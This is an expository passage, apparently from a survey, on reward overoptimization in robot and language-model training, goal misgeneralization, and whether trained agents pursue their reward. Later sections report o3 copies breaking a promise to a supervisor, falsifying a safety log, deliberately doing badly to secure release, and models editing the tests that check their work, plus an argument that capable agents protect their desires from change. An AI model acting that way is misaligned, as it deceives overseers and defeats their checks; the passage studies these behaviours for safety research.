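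Larger reward models and more comparisons both improved gold scores, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early. It did not improve the gold score at any distance from the starting policy, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

### What later work found

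Some newer methods, called direct alignment algorithms, skip the reward model and train the language model directly on people's comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov et al., 2024) found that these methods overoptimize too, and that quality often starts to fall before training has gone through the data once. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fit these results. Rafailov and colleagues tried correcting for length, since such models tend to write longer answers, but this didn't prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

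A second question was how far a policy can safely move, given the amount of data behind its reward. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proved a limit for a simple model in which the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ:

gain in true reward ≤ σ√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here K is the KL divergence the policy may use, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the fraction of all answers that suit a given prompt. The square root arises because the best of N draws from a bell curve lies roughly σ√(2 log N) above the average. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so they can't support a larger gain than picking the best of those answers would give. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the starting policy brings no more true reward but gives the policy more room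 to exploit errors.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge and up to 300,000 comparisons, and the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. It implies that adding comparisons raises the limit slowly. With p at 1, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the limit by only about 40%.

### How training reweights behavior

These curves describe an average over all answers. To find out which behaviors become more common, we can use the best policy under RLHF's KL penalty, which multiplies each starting probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results. To see why this policy is best, let y be one complete answer or, for a robot, one complete run at a task. Training maximizes

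Σ π(y)r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π₀(y)]

where π₀ is the starting policy and β is the strength of the penalty. The reweighted policy is

π_β(y) = π₀(y)e^(r(y)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ π₀(y)e^(r(y)/β)

Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β log[π_β(y)/π₀(y)] + β log Z. If we substitute this for r(y), the objective becomes

β log Z − β · KL(π‖π_β)

The first term is the same for every π. The divergence in the second term is zero if π equals π_β and positive otherwise, so π_β is the best policy. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change π_β, because the numerator and Z scale by the same factor. Real training only approximates this solution, since a network has limited capacity and a robot can't choose how the world responds to its actions.

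We can now sort the runs into classes, such as successes and different kinds of failure. If class c has a share p₀(c) of the starting policy's runs, its share after training is

p_β(c) = p₀(c) · M_c / M

where M_c is the average of e^(r/β) within the class and M is the average over all runs. When β is large, the policy changes little and e^(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β. The new share is then approximately

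p_β(c) ≈ p₀(c) · [1 + (r̄_c − r̄)/β]

where r̄_c is the mean reward in the class and r̄ is the mean over all runs. Under weak optimization, therefore, a kind of behavior becomes more common exactly when its mean reward is above the average. A failure doesn't have to score higher than a success to grow. It only has to score higher than most of what the policy currently does, which is easy when the policy is bad at the task.

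### Opening the wrong drawer

*CriticHack* studied such a failure in a simulated robot arm. The arm's task was to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 millimeters. The upper drawer was already partly open, and a run counted as a wrong-object failure if the arm failed the task but pulled the upper drawer more than 20 millimeters further. The reward was Robometer's estimated probability of success at the end of the run.

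Before training, the average reward was 0.32. The table shows what the formula predicts if 1/β is 2 and every run earns the mean reward of its class:

| Outcome | Share before | Mean reward | e^(2r) | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.64 | 3.60 | 29.7% |
| Wrong-object failure | 14.1% | 0.61 | 3.39 | 22.9% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | 0.18 | 1.43 | 47.3% |

Successes and wrong-object failures both grow at the expense of the other failures, in which the robot usually made little progress.

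We can use the same numbers to calculate when wrong-object failures would stop becoming more common. As training changes the mix of runs, the average reward rises, and these failures start to decline once it passes 0.61, when successes outnumber the other failures by about 14 to 1. By then, wrong-object failures would make up 37% of all runs. To bring them back down to 14.1%, 1/β would have to reach about 54. Training on this reward would therefore teach a beginner robot to open the wrong drawer, but not a robot that already succeeded nearly every time.

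Training the policy against Robometer raised success by an average of 10.2 percentage points and wrong-object failures by 10.9, across five runs of 5,040 attempts each. Each resulting policy was tested on 512 starting conditions. Training on the true reward, the simulator's own measure of how far the middle drawer had opened, raised success by an average of 13.9 points across five runs. Wrong-object failures rose by 1.6 points, a change small enough to be due to chance. The task and the training method were the same, so the difference must come from the reward.

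Training on other learned rewards also raised both success and wrong-object failures. With RoboReward, success rose by 5.9 points and wrong-object failures by 11.6. Robometer recommends a different reward, which combines estimated progress with a success detector that ends the episode. Training on that reward raised success by 5.7 points and wrong-object failures by 11.1.

The researchers also used a second policy and drawer layout to compare attempts from the same starting conditions before and after training. Across five training runs, of the failures that didn't involve the wrong object, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures, and 50 wrong-object failures became successes. Training had mostly replaced attempts in which the robot achieved little, as the formula predicts.

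The failure also carried over to a physical robot arm. The researchers trained policies in simulation and ran them on the real arm without further training, with 120 trials for each row of this table:

| Training reward | Success | Wrong-object failure |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| True completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The 95% interval for the difference in wrong-object failures between the two rewards is wide, from about 4 to 25 points, but it excludes zero. These trials show that the learned behavior works on real hardware. They don't show that a robot would learn it by training on real hardware, although the same error appeared when Robometer scored videos of the real trials.

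A household robot would fail similarly if it vacuumed the hallway rug when its owner had asked for the bedroom rug. If most early attempts ended with the robot stuck in a doorway, a clean hallway rug would look like a great improvement.

### Why the usual checks miss it

Before trusting a learned reward, an engineer would probably check whether it gives successes higher scores than failures and whether success rises during training. Robometer passed both checks here.

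A common measure for the first check is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. It is 1 for a perfect reward and 0.5 for random scores. On the starting policy's runs, Robometer had an AUROC of .850. But when the researchers compared successes with wrong-object failures only, it was .539, barely better than chance. The first figure is an average over the two kinds of failure, weighted by how common they are:

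0.850 = 0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914

In the second layout, Robometer gave wrong-object failures higher scores than successes, and 13 of the 16 highest-scoring runs were wrong-object failures. The overall AUROC was still .813, because only 72 of the 424 failures involved the wrong drawer, which gave them 17% of the weight. The other 352 were easy to recognize, and Robometer's AUROC for them was .914.

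To find the source of the error, the researchers changed the instruction and scored the same videos again. With the instruction "pick up the cup", all the scores fell to almost zero. With an instruction to open the top drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to runs in which the robot had opened the middle one, averaging 0.75 against 0.60. It evidently distinguishes opening a drawer from picking up a cup, but not one drawer from another. The researchers suggest training reward models on more examples in which a robot performs the right action on the wrong object.

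A stronger KL penalty wouldn't solve the problem. Wrong-object failures grew steadily as the policy moved away from its starting point, so keeping it closer would reduce success along with the failures. Stopping early wouldn't help either, because there was no early period in which only success improved.

When optimization is strong, the mean reward of a class matters less than whether the class contains the highest scores. The researchers tested this with a simpler policy that could only choose among 24 fixed patterns of random noise, each of which led the robot to move differently. They trained two such policies with an algorithm that concentrated on the best-scoring patterns. In one, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 of 64 runs and successes fell from 12 to 4. In the other, wrong-object failures rose from 14 to 53 and successes fell from 10 to 4. Gao and colleagues had measured this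 fall in true performance. The same formula therefore covers an early stage, in which success and a specific failure rise together, and a later one, in which the failure displaces success.

### Predicting the failure before training

The reweighting formula uses only the starting policy's runs and their rewards, so it can make predictions before training begins. *CriticHack* tested these predictions on a task in which a robot had to place a bright red cube on a wooden block. A second cube, the decoy, was either blue or almost the same red. The starting policy mostly chose a cube by its position, so when it stacked the decoy, it did so instead of stacking the target. The relevant comparison was therefore between these two outcomes, not between stacking the decoy and the average of all runs.

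With the near-red decoy, Robometer gave higher scores to cubes taken from the second of the two positions, whichever cube it was. The researchers made three predictions:

- With the target in the first position and the near-red decoy in the second, decoy stacks averaged 0.67 and target stacks 0.55, so wrong-object stacks should grow. They rose from 20% to 69% of runs.
- With the two cubes swapped, target stacks averaged 0.73 and decoy stacks 0.52, so wrong-object stacks should not grow. They fell from 18% to zero.
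- With the target in the first position and training on both decoy colors, Robometer's low scores for the blue decoy outweighed its preference for the second position. Wrong-object stacks should again not grow, and they fell from 18% to zero.

The second case shows how much the prediction depends on the comparison chosen. The decoy stacks' average of 0.52 was well above the overall average of 0.34, so the simple form of the rule would have predicted growth. To choose the right comparison, a designer has to know which behaviors the policy can exchange for one another. A designer could easily find a comparison that fits after seeing the results, but here the researchers fixed their predictions in advance.

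The researchers turned the rule into a test for any new reward. The designer runs the starting policy, labels each run as a success, a wrong-object failure or another kind of failure, and scores all the runs with the reward. If wrong-object failures score higher on average than the runs they compete with, training will probably make them more common. The test took 120 to 512 runs, compared with 5,040 for training a policy once. It was right in all nine of their studies, and in seven of them they made the prediction before training.

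In a simulator, a program can label trials by looking up how far each drawer has moved, but in a house somebody has to watch the videos. A developer can manage a few hundred videos, but that is a lot to ask of an owner. With fewer, the averages become unreliable. The starting policy's 120 trials on the physical arm included only 10 wrong-object failures. Their average score was 0.59, compared with 0.10 for all trials, which was a clear warning, but a smaller difference could have been due to chance. The test also covers only failures that the starting policy already produces and that somebody has thought to label, so it can't detect a trick that the robot discovers during training.

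### Removing the reward for the wrong object

The researchers' repair changes the images that Robometer receives. After each run, the program restores the saved simulation state for each of the eight video frames. It leaves the robot and the middle drawer as they were, returns the other drawers to their starting positions, and renders the image again. Robometer then scores the new images with the original instruction. If the robot opened only the upper drawer, the new images show a robot that has opened nothing.

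On the starting policy's runs, this lowered the mean reward for wrong-object failures from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new average of 0.27, while successes still averaged 0.61. Training on the new reward raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9, about the same as training on true completion. In the stacking task, wrong-object stacks disappeared and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the physical arm, policies trained on the new reward had 10.8% wrong-object failures, compared with 24.2% for policies trained on the original Robometer reward, and succeeded about equally often.

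Two controls show why the reset is necessary. Rendering the images again without moving anything back did not help. A simpler rule that removed the reward whenever another drawer had moved by more than a millimeter did not help either. Under the starting policy, the robot had nudged another drawer that far in 85 of its 88 successful runs, so the rule removed the reward from nearly all of them. After training with this rule, the robot succeeded in only 25 of 512 runs.

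The repair needs no human labels, but it needs a simulator that stores the state of every object and can redraw the scene with some of them moved. A household robot has only the images its camera took. It could train in a simulated copy of a house before delivery, as the policies on the physical arm did, but it couldn't compute the same reward from its experience in the real house. An image-editing model might be able to move the objects back in the robot's images, but its errors would become part of the reward.

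Labels offer another solution. The researchers trained a small classifier on 384 labeled runs to recognize success at the drawer task, then multiplied its score by Robometer's. In the second layout, the combined score raised success by 15.5 points, compared with 8.4 for Robometer alone, and wrong-object failures did not increase. The classifier alone did just as well as the combination. To use this method, an owner would have to label hundreds of runs for a single task.

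### When a detector reports success too early

A rising success rate can conceal wrong-object failures, but other errors in the reward prevent success altogether. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona et al., 2026) used a vision-language model to detect success for a simulated arm that had to fit a nut onto a peg. During training, the reward rose while the true success rate stayed at zero.

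On a second task, moving a can to its proper place, the detector recognized every finished attempt in video clips cut from successful demonstrations. But it also reported success in 26.1% of the clips that ended before the robot had finished, often when the robot had only picked up the can. The remedy, Demo2Reward, improves the detector's instruction and leaves the detector unchanged. A second model repeatedly rewrites the instruction, and the program keeps a new version if it reduces the total error on the demonstration clips, with a false positive counting 100 times as much as a missed success. The best instruction for the can task reduced the false positive rate to zero, but with it the detector recognized only 68.8% of successes.

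This made the detector slightly worse by one measure, as the average gap in reward between finished and unfinished clips fell from 0.739 to 0.688. Training still worked much better, probably because the false positives were concentrated on one behavior, picking up the can. As with the flattened rug, a policy can learn the behavior that fools the detector. Missed successes slow learning, but they don't reward the robot for doing the wrong thing.

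Gumbsch and colleagues also trained a physical arm to put a lid on a pot. The arm learned about as well with the improved instruction as with a hand-written test of success, and after around 100 episodes its success rate was 20% higher than with the original instruction. The method needs only a few demonstrations, which a household robot's manufacturer could easily supply. But every clip comes from an attempt that eventually succeeded, so the clips contain no wrong-object failures, and a false positive rate of zero on them wouldn't rule out the problem with the drawers.

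### Scores that depend on the wording

A reward can also change when only the wording of the instruction changes. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* measured this with 2,390 recordings of real robots and 21,673 rewordings of their instructions. Models scored the recordings from 1 to 5, and a contradiction meant that a model gave the same recording a 1 or 2 under one wording and a 4 or 5 under another. In one example, the scores for "Pick radish, then place in pink bowl" and "After picking radish, place in pink bowl" were at opposite ends of the scale.

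Contradictions were most common when the new wording switched between describing the action and describing the desired result. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave contradictory answers on 61% of these recordings and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 16%. The two RoboReward models, which had trained on robot recordings, did so on 9% and 11%. Larger models were not more consistent, and reasoning before answering didn't reliably help.

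If a new wording raised every score by the same amount, training would be unaffected, because a constant drops out of the reweighting formula. Harm comes from changes in the order of the scores. The researchers tested this by having each model pick the best of 20 attempts at the same task. The table compares three models that had almost the same average error:

| Model | Average error | Contradictions | Points lost against the best attempt |
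|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.97 | 61% | 1.33 |
| GPT-5.1 | 1.02 | 30% | 0.82 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.97 | 16% | 0.58 |

Picking at random lost 1.40 points, so the least consistent of the three was hardly better than chance. Across 11 models, the correlation between contradictions and points lost was 0.88. This doesn't prove that inconsistency itself causes bad choices, because the correlation is between different models and no robot learned from these scores.

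Averaging the scores over several wordings reduced both contradictions and errors but required more queries. When a small model was trained with a penalty for giving different scores to different wordings, its contradictions on the hardest rewordings fell from 20% to 6%. Most of this improvement probably came from training on robot recordings rather than from the penalty, since the smaller RoboReward model reached 9% without it. A reward can be consistent across wordings and still be wrong, and neither method would teach a model to tell one drawer from another.

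### Keeping appearance from outweighing failure

Some rewards add up several scores, such as one for completing the task and one for image quality. This is common for world models, networks that generate video of what would happen if a robot took a given action. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward as an Agent for Embodied World Models*, trained such models with existing video rewards and found four ways bad videos earned high scores. In some, blur or shadows hid physical errors. Others showed almost no movement, simplified the background, or appeared to follow the instruction while violating the laws of physics.

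Their own reward has a score for the task (T), one for physical plausibility (P) and one for visual quality (V), each between 0 and 1:

R = (0.70T + 0.20P + 0.10V)(0.5 + 0.5P)

Although the task has the largest weight, this formula can still score a complete failure above partial progress. A flawless-looking video of a complete failure (T = 0, P = V = 1) scores 0.30. A video with real partial progress (T = 0.45) but major physical errors (P = 0.25) and poor image quality (V = 0.3) scores only 0.25, so training would favor the failure. Li and colleagues therefore added a gate that sets the reward to zero if the evidence shows that the task failed, or if the video doesn't show enough to tell.

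They tested the gate on 80 difficult clips, of which 60 deserved no reward and 20 showed real progress. Without the gate, their system gave a positive reward to 48 of the 60 and zero to 3 of the 20. With it, the system made neither error. With a different underlying model, the gate reduced undeserved rewards from 51 to 3. These figures are probably optimistic, because the researchers had used the same clips while developing the system, and an automatic process had supplied the correct answers.

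Under the growth rule, training makes recognized failures rarer because the gate puts their reward below any positive average. The gate does nothing about failures the system doesn't recognize. If the robot acts on the wrong object, the rules limit T to 0.2, but a flawless video would still earn 0.44 unless the gate treated it as a failure. On a hard task where most attempts earn less than 0.44, wrong-object failures could still become more common.

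A simple gate of this kind would give a cleaning robot a reward for a clean-looking rug only when its dust sensor also detects that the rug is clean. But Li and colleagues scored only generated videos, so their results don't show how well a gate would work on a physical robot.

### Sycophancy grows by the same rule

Sycophancy in language models grows in the same way as wrong-object failures. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, define it as agreeing with a false belief that the user has stated or implied. Let p be the probability that the starting policy agrees with such a belief. After training with a KL penalty, this probability changes by

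p(1 − p)(M_agree − M_correct) / Z

where M_agree and M_correct are the averages of e^(r/β) over answers that agree with the user and answers that correct the mistake. Under weak optimization, agreement becomes more common if its mean reward is higher than that of correction. With only two classes, this is the same as being above the average. The factor p(1 − p) means that a language model which almost never agrees with false beliefs has little to amplify. If it agrees half the time, the effect is about 25 times as large as if it agrees 1% of the time, for the same difference in reward.

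The difference in reward between agreeing and correcting answers comes from the people who compare them. If their choices fit the Bradley-Terry formula, the difference in mean reward equals the average log-odds that they prefer agreement to correction. This average can be negative even when most people prefer agreement in most pairs. Suppose that 55% of people prefer the agreeing answer in 90% of pairs, and that 95% prefer the correction in the other 10%. The log-odds are 0.20 and −2.94, so the average is −0.11 and the reward favors correction.

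To see how often real reward models favor agreement, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a mistaken suggestion from the user, or had the user object to a first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. They then tested the prediction with best-of-n sampling. As n increased, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favored agreement and fell on the others. A language model trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than it had been before the training.

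The best-documented problem common to robots with learned rewards and language models trained with RLHF is therefore that optimization makes a failure more common when the reward scores it above average. In both cases, researchers could predict whether a particular kind of failure would become more common by measuring how the reward scored it. The evidence from robots is stronger on one point, because *CriticHack* made most of its predictions before full reinforcement learning, while Shapira and colleagues tested theirs mainly by selecting among finished answers. The errors have different causes. Robometer can't reliably tell which drawer the instruction refers to, whereas a reward model that favors agreement may be reproducing people's preferences accurately.

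Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because that person may share the mistake in the prompt. A household robot's owner may likewise both give the instructions and grade the results. If she wrongly believes the bedroom is already clean, she may give a good grade to a robot that skips it.

They also derive the smallest correction that keeps sycophancy from increasing. It subtracts β log(M_agree/M_correct) from the reward for agreeing with a false belief whenever that quantity is positive. For the drawer, the same calculation gives a penalty of about 0.30, using the class averages from the first table and 1/β = 2. This penalty would keep wrong-object failures at 14.1% and lower their reward from 0.61 to 0.31, close to the original average.

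Shapira and colleagues did not train a language model with their correction, though they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy. The correction requires a detector that recognizes agreement with a false belief, just as the drawer penalty would require one that recognizes the wrong drawer. The policy would also be optimizing against the detector, so it could exploit the detector's mistakes, for example by implying agreement without stating it.

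## Whether the trained agent pursues its reward

The robot arm that opened the wrong drawer and the chatbots that agreed with their users' mistakes learned from rewards that contained errors. Even an error-free reward would not determine what an agent learns to pursue, because training tests the agent in only a limited set of situations. Here, an agent "pursues" an outcome if its choices keep leading toward it when circumstances change, whether or not the agent has anything like a conscious aim.

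### Three goals that fit the same training

Suppose the cleaning robot trains in a house where all the dirt is visible to its camera, and a scale under its dust bag makes its reward exactly equal to the grams it removes. Whenever it removes 20 grams, the floor looks clean in its camera image and the reward program outputs 20. The robot could have learned to pursue a clean house, a clean-looking image or a high number from the reward program. All three goals lead to the same actions throughout training, so we couldn't tell which one it has learned by training it longer in this house.

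To find out, the designer has to make the goals conflict. She could prepare three rooms and let the robot clean only one:

| Room | Dirt removed | Final camera image | Reward program's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedroom | 20 grams | Looks dirty, because the floor is stained | 0, because the program is off |
| Hallway | 0 | Spotless, because the crumbs slide under a cabinet | 0 |
| Study | 0 | Looks dirty | 20, because of a fault |

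She has to switch off learning during the test, or the reward in the study would teach the robot to go there. The robot also needs a way to predict what will happen in each room, such as a map on which she has entered these facts. She should then swap the rooms' roles and repeat the test, since the robot may pick the study only because its door is nearest. The robot pursues a clean house if its choice follows the removable dirt from room to room, and the reward number if its choice follows the faulty program.

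A simple robot may fit none of these descriptions. If its policy can't use a map, it will choose rooms by how they look from the doorway, or head for the kitchen because most of the dirt in training was there.

### Turner's argument

*When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on an online forum, grew out of a dispute between the AI researcher Alex Turner and the writer gwern. Turner argued in 2022 that trained agents do not, in general, pursue reward. By a "reward optimizer" he meant an agent that reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward, as the robot would if it preferred the study to the bedroom. His argument covers learning methods that adjust the policy directly, and it runs as follows:

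1. Reward changes the policy, but the policy doesn't have to represent it. When robots practiced with the steps-to-go reward, for example, the return only determined how strongly an update favored an action the robot had already taken.
2. The update strengthens whatever processing led to the action. If the robot recognized crumbs and drove toward them, it becomes more likely to do both again.
3. Early in training, no processing about reward contributes to the robot's actions, so there is none to strengthen.
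4. By the time the agent can model its reward program, it already has other goals, and it judges plans by those. The fact that the study pays 20 gives a dirt-seeking robot no reason to go there. With enough foresight, it even has a reason to stay away, because the visit would train it to seek out the study and it would then collect less dirt.

Turner argues that selecting for policies that earn a lot of reward need not produce agents that pursue reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. In the training house, that includes clean floors and clean-looking images. Similarly, evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet few people make that their aim.

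A second objection is that Q-learning provably finds the policy with the highest return in simple settings, and in the study that policy would collect the faulty reward. But the proof only holds if the agent keeps trying every action in every situation. A household robot can't safely do this, because it would soon drive down the stairs. Turner gives the example of a very rewarding drug on the other side of the world, which no learning process forces anyone to try.

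The premise about early training is the weakest. It fits a robot that starts with random weights and has never encountered the concept of reward. But a language model has already been trained on text about reward, graders and reinforcement learning before its own reinforcement learning begins, so it may already have some processing about reward that reinforcement learning could strengthen. Turner has since accepted this point and considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022, though he still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce it.

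### Agents that plan with a reward model

Gwern objects that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Some agents predict the consequences of several plans, score each plan with a reward function and carry out the one that scores highest. Sorg and colleagues' worm-eating bird was one such agent. It used its reward function in every decision, so the claim that reward acts only through training doesn't apply to it.

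Even so, knowing that a robot plans with a reward function doesn't tell us which room it would choose. One robot might predict the number its reward program will output, expect 20 in the study, and go there. Another might predict how many grams each plan will remove and apply the reward formula to that prediction. It would expect 20 in the bedroom and go there, although the program is off. Both robots maximize a predicted reward, and they would have behaved identically in the training house.

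The disagreement is therefore partly about which agents matter. Turner's argument is strongest for a policy that maps images directly to actions, and it weakens as an agent relies more on comparing predicted rewards.

### When learned values depart from the reward

Many planners can't look far enough ahead to add up every reward, so they use learned values to judge the state a plan will lead to. Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, analyzes a hypothetical future AI that works this way, as he believes the human brain does. The AI has a fixed reward function and two learning processes. One learns how the world works and finds plans. The other adjusts the agent's desires, which take the form of a value function, to match the rewards it receives. According to *New version of intro to brain-like AGI safety*, the human reward function is centered on the hypothalamus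 and brainstem and scores pain as bad and eating when hungry as good.

The agent uses its value function to choose a plan and receives the reward only after it acts, so the value it assigns to anything it hasn't tried can differ from the reward. Byrnes gives the example of his own refusal to smoke. Cigarettes would probably be rewarding, and smoking them would make him want more, but he avoids them because he doesn't want that desire. As long as he doesn't smoke, he never receives the reward that would correct the value.

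The cleaning robot shows what can happen if an agent does try a faulty source of reward. Suppose the designer leaves learning on during the three-room test, and each visit moves the robot's value estimate for a room a tenth of the way toward the reward it received. The estimate starts at 20 for the bedroom, where the program is now off, and at 0 for the study. After seven visits to each room, the estimate has fallen to 9.6 for the bedroom and risen to 10.4 for the study. The robot began by pursuing dirt, but it now prefers the study, where the fault produces reward. If it had never explored the study, it would not have learned about the reward there.

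Byrnes calls the two dangers over-sculpting and under-sculpting. Over-sculpting can occur if updates continue, because the agent's desires fit the reward function more and more closely, including its errors, and the agent learns to exploit them. Under-sculpting can occur if updates stop, because the agent's desires may never come to match what the designer meant. Byrnes expects that a capable agent with plans for the distant future will usually try to protect its present desires from change. He calls this a strong default rather than a certainty, because people often welcome changes in what they want.

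Stopping all updates early would help only if the agent learned the intended desire first, and Byrnes doubts that it would. An agent scolded for misleading people could learn either not to mislead them or not to get caught. He expects it to learn the second lesson first, because the scolding follows directly from getting caught.

Byrnes finds more promise in stopping updates selectively, and suggests that human compassion works this way. On his account, the brain learns to recognize other people's feelings when those people are physically present, then applies what it has learned to absent people without revising it. A cleaning robot could similarly update its idea of a clean floor only when the owner inspects. But between inspections it would have to apply a fixed idea to new cases, such as the soil in a flowerpot or a half-finished jigsaw puzzle on the rug. Byrnes regards such extrapolation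 as the main danger of under-sculpting, and offers no solution.

His argument is about machines that nobody has built, and it depends on a contested reading of neuroscience. But experiments on much simpler agents confirm that a value function can differ from the reward that trained it.

### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents whose reward was correct throughout training. They define goal misgeneralization as a failure in which an agent in new conditions still acts competently but earns little reward, apparently because it is pursuing something else. An agent that got stuck because it had lost its skill would be failing in a different way.

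Their best-known experiment used CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to pass obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. Reaching the coin gave a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. During training, the coin was always against a wall at the right end. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level. It still avoided the obstacles, so it had kept its skill.

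In other experiments, different features took the place of the coin's position:

- In one maze, the agent learned to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner. With the cheese elsewhere, it still went to the corner.
- In another, the agent learned to reach a yellow line. When it had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time, so it had learned the color rather than the shape.
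- In a third, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although half of them were useless.

The key-collecting agent shows how a means can become a goal. While keys were scarce, collecting every key was an excellent strategy, and it gave the agent something to pursue long before each reward.

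Langosco and colleagues then examined the CoinRun agent's value function and policy separately. The value estimates did not track the reward. They were highest near the end wall, and the presence of a coin had no detectable effect on them, which suggested that the agent was trying to reach the wall. But the policy did not follow the value estimates. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it in all 114 cases where it got that far, even though its value estimates were highest just before the wall.

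More varied training helped, but the amount needed differed between games. Placing the coin at random in 2% of CoinRun levels greatly reduced the failure. In the cheese maze, the agent kept relying on the corner until the cheese could appear in a fairly large region around it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment and found that spreading coins over the last 20% of the level during training was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent with a different algorithm learned to go for the coin by continuing to train in the changed levels without reward.

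These results support half of Turner's case. The trained agents did not pursue their reward, but they did not pursue the designer's goal either. Because these networks received only the pixels of a game, the results can't show what an agent would do if it understood, as language models do, that it was being scored.

### Whether language models pursue the grader's approval

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call a language model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader (the automated process that scores its output) and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Their test resembles swapping the rooms, except that they swap the model's beliefs.

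The researchers write thousands of documents, such as news articles and training manuals, that describe a fictional world. In one version, OpenAI's grader prefers single quotation marks in computer code and users prefer double ones. In the other, the preferences are reversed. They train one copy of the model on each set and compare the code the two copies write. If both copies follow the grader's preference, they will use different quotation marks. The documents describe only the preferences and never show a model acting on them, so the copies can't imitate an example.

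The grader and the user must want different things. In early trials with documents about only one party, models often inferred that the others would want the same thing, so a model that wrote single quotes could have been trying to please the user.

To check the method, the researchers trained three models, each to please a known party. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party for all three. But on the other three sets of tasks, the model trained to please users slightly favored the grader, perhaps because the original model already did.

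Højmark and colleagues tested four saved copies of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of reinforcement learning, before any safety training. Later copies sided with the grader more often, on average, across 14 sets of coding tasks. The copies' preferences changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership.

A further test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed for its task. The documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty, or the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise:

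| Copy of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A second test, in which the model could falsify a safety log, showed a similar pattern. So by late in training, whether this model kept its word depended largely on what it believed the grader wanted.

Training that rewards cheating strengthens the tendency to shift toward the grader's preferred style. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained two models on programming tasks until they learned to edit the tests that checked their work. The average shift rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for the model based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for the one based on Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned editing tests, which suggests that the models had learned something broader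 than that one form of cheating.

The rise during training is the most convincing result, because a flaw in the documents would affect early and late copies of the model alike. But the result comes from one training run and mostly short tasks, and the method assumes that the documents change the model's beliefs and little else.

### What the models write about their graders

OpenAI researchers had already noticed the trend in o3's written reasoning. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about scoring or oversight that isn't part of the task's story. Metagaming became more common during the same stage of training, even in tasks where the length of the reasoning hardly changed.

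Later training had mixed effects. In the log task, metagaming fell from 54.9% of samples in the late copy to 2.7% in the released o3, and misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The researchers can't yet tell whether the model acquired better motives or stopped writing its reasoning down. In a task where a high score would block the model's release, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misaligned actions, such as deliberately doing badly, rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

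If a model doesn't mention the grader, that is only weak evidence that it ignores the grader. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report in which a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading.

Cheating is also weak evidence of reward-seeking, because a model can learn to edit tests as a habit, just as the CoinRun agent learned to run right. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that every frontier model it tested exploited flaws in its task specifications, and that reinforcement learning for reasoning substantially raised the rate. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's review *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a finding that 72% of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit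 rationale, and that models often presented their exploits as legitimate problem-solving.

A critic in the discussion *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* similarly argues that Claude Opus behaves as if it were obeying an overpowering urge instead of trying to satisfy a user or a judge. The o3 results are hard to explain as an urge alone, because the same copy of the model behaved in opposite ways depending on which beliefs it had acquired.

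They still fall short of Turner's definition. Breaking the promise also completed the task, so the late copy never had to choose between earning reward and doing the task. In one transcript that comes closer, a user asked for a random odd number, a stray block of data revealed a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4. The researchers picked that example by hand, so it shows that such choices occur but not how often.

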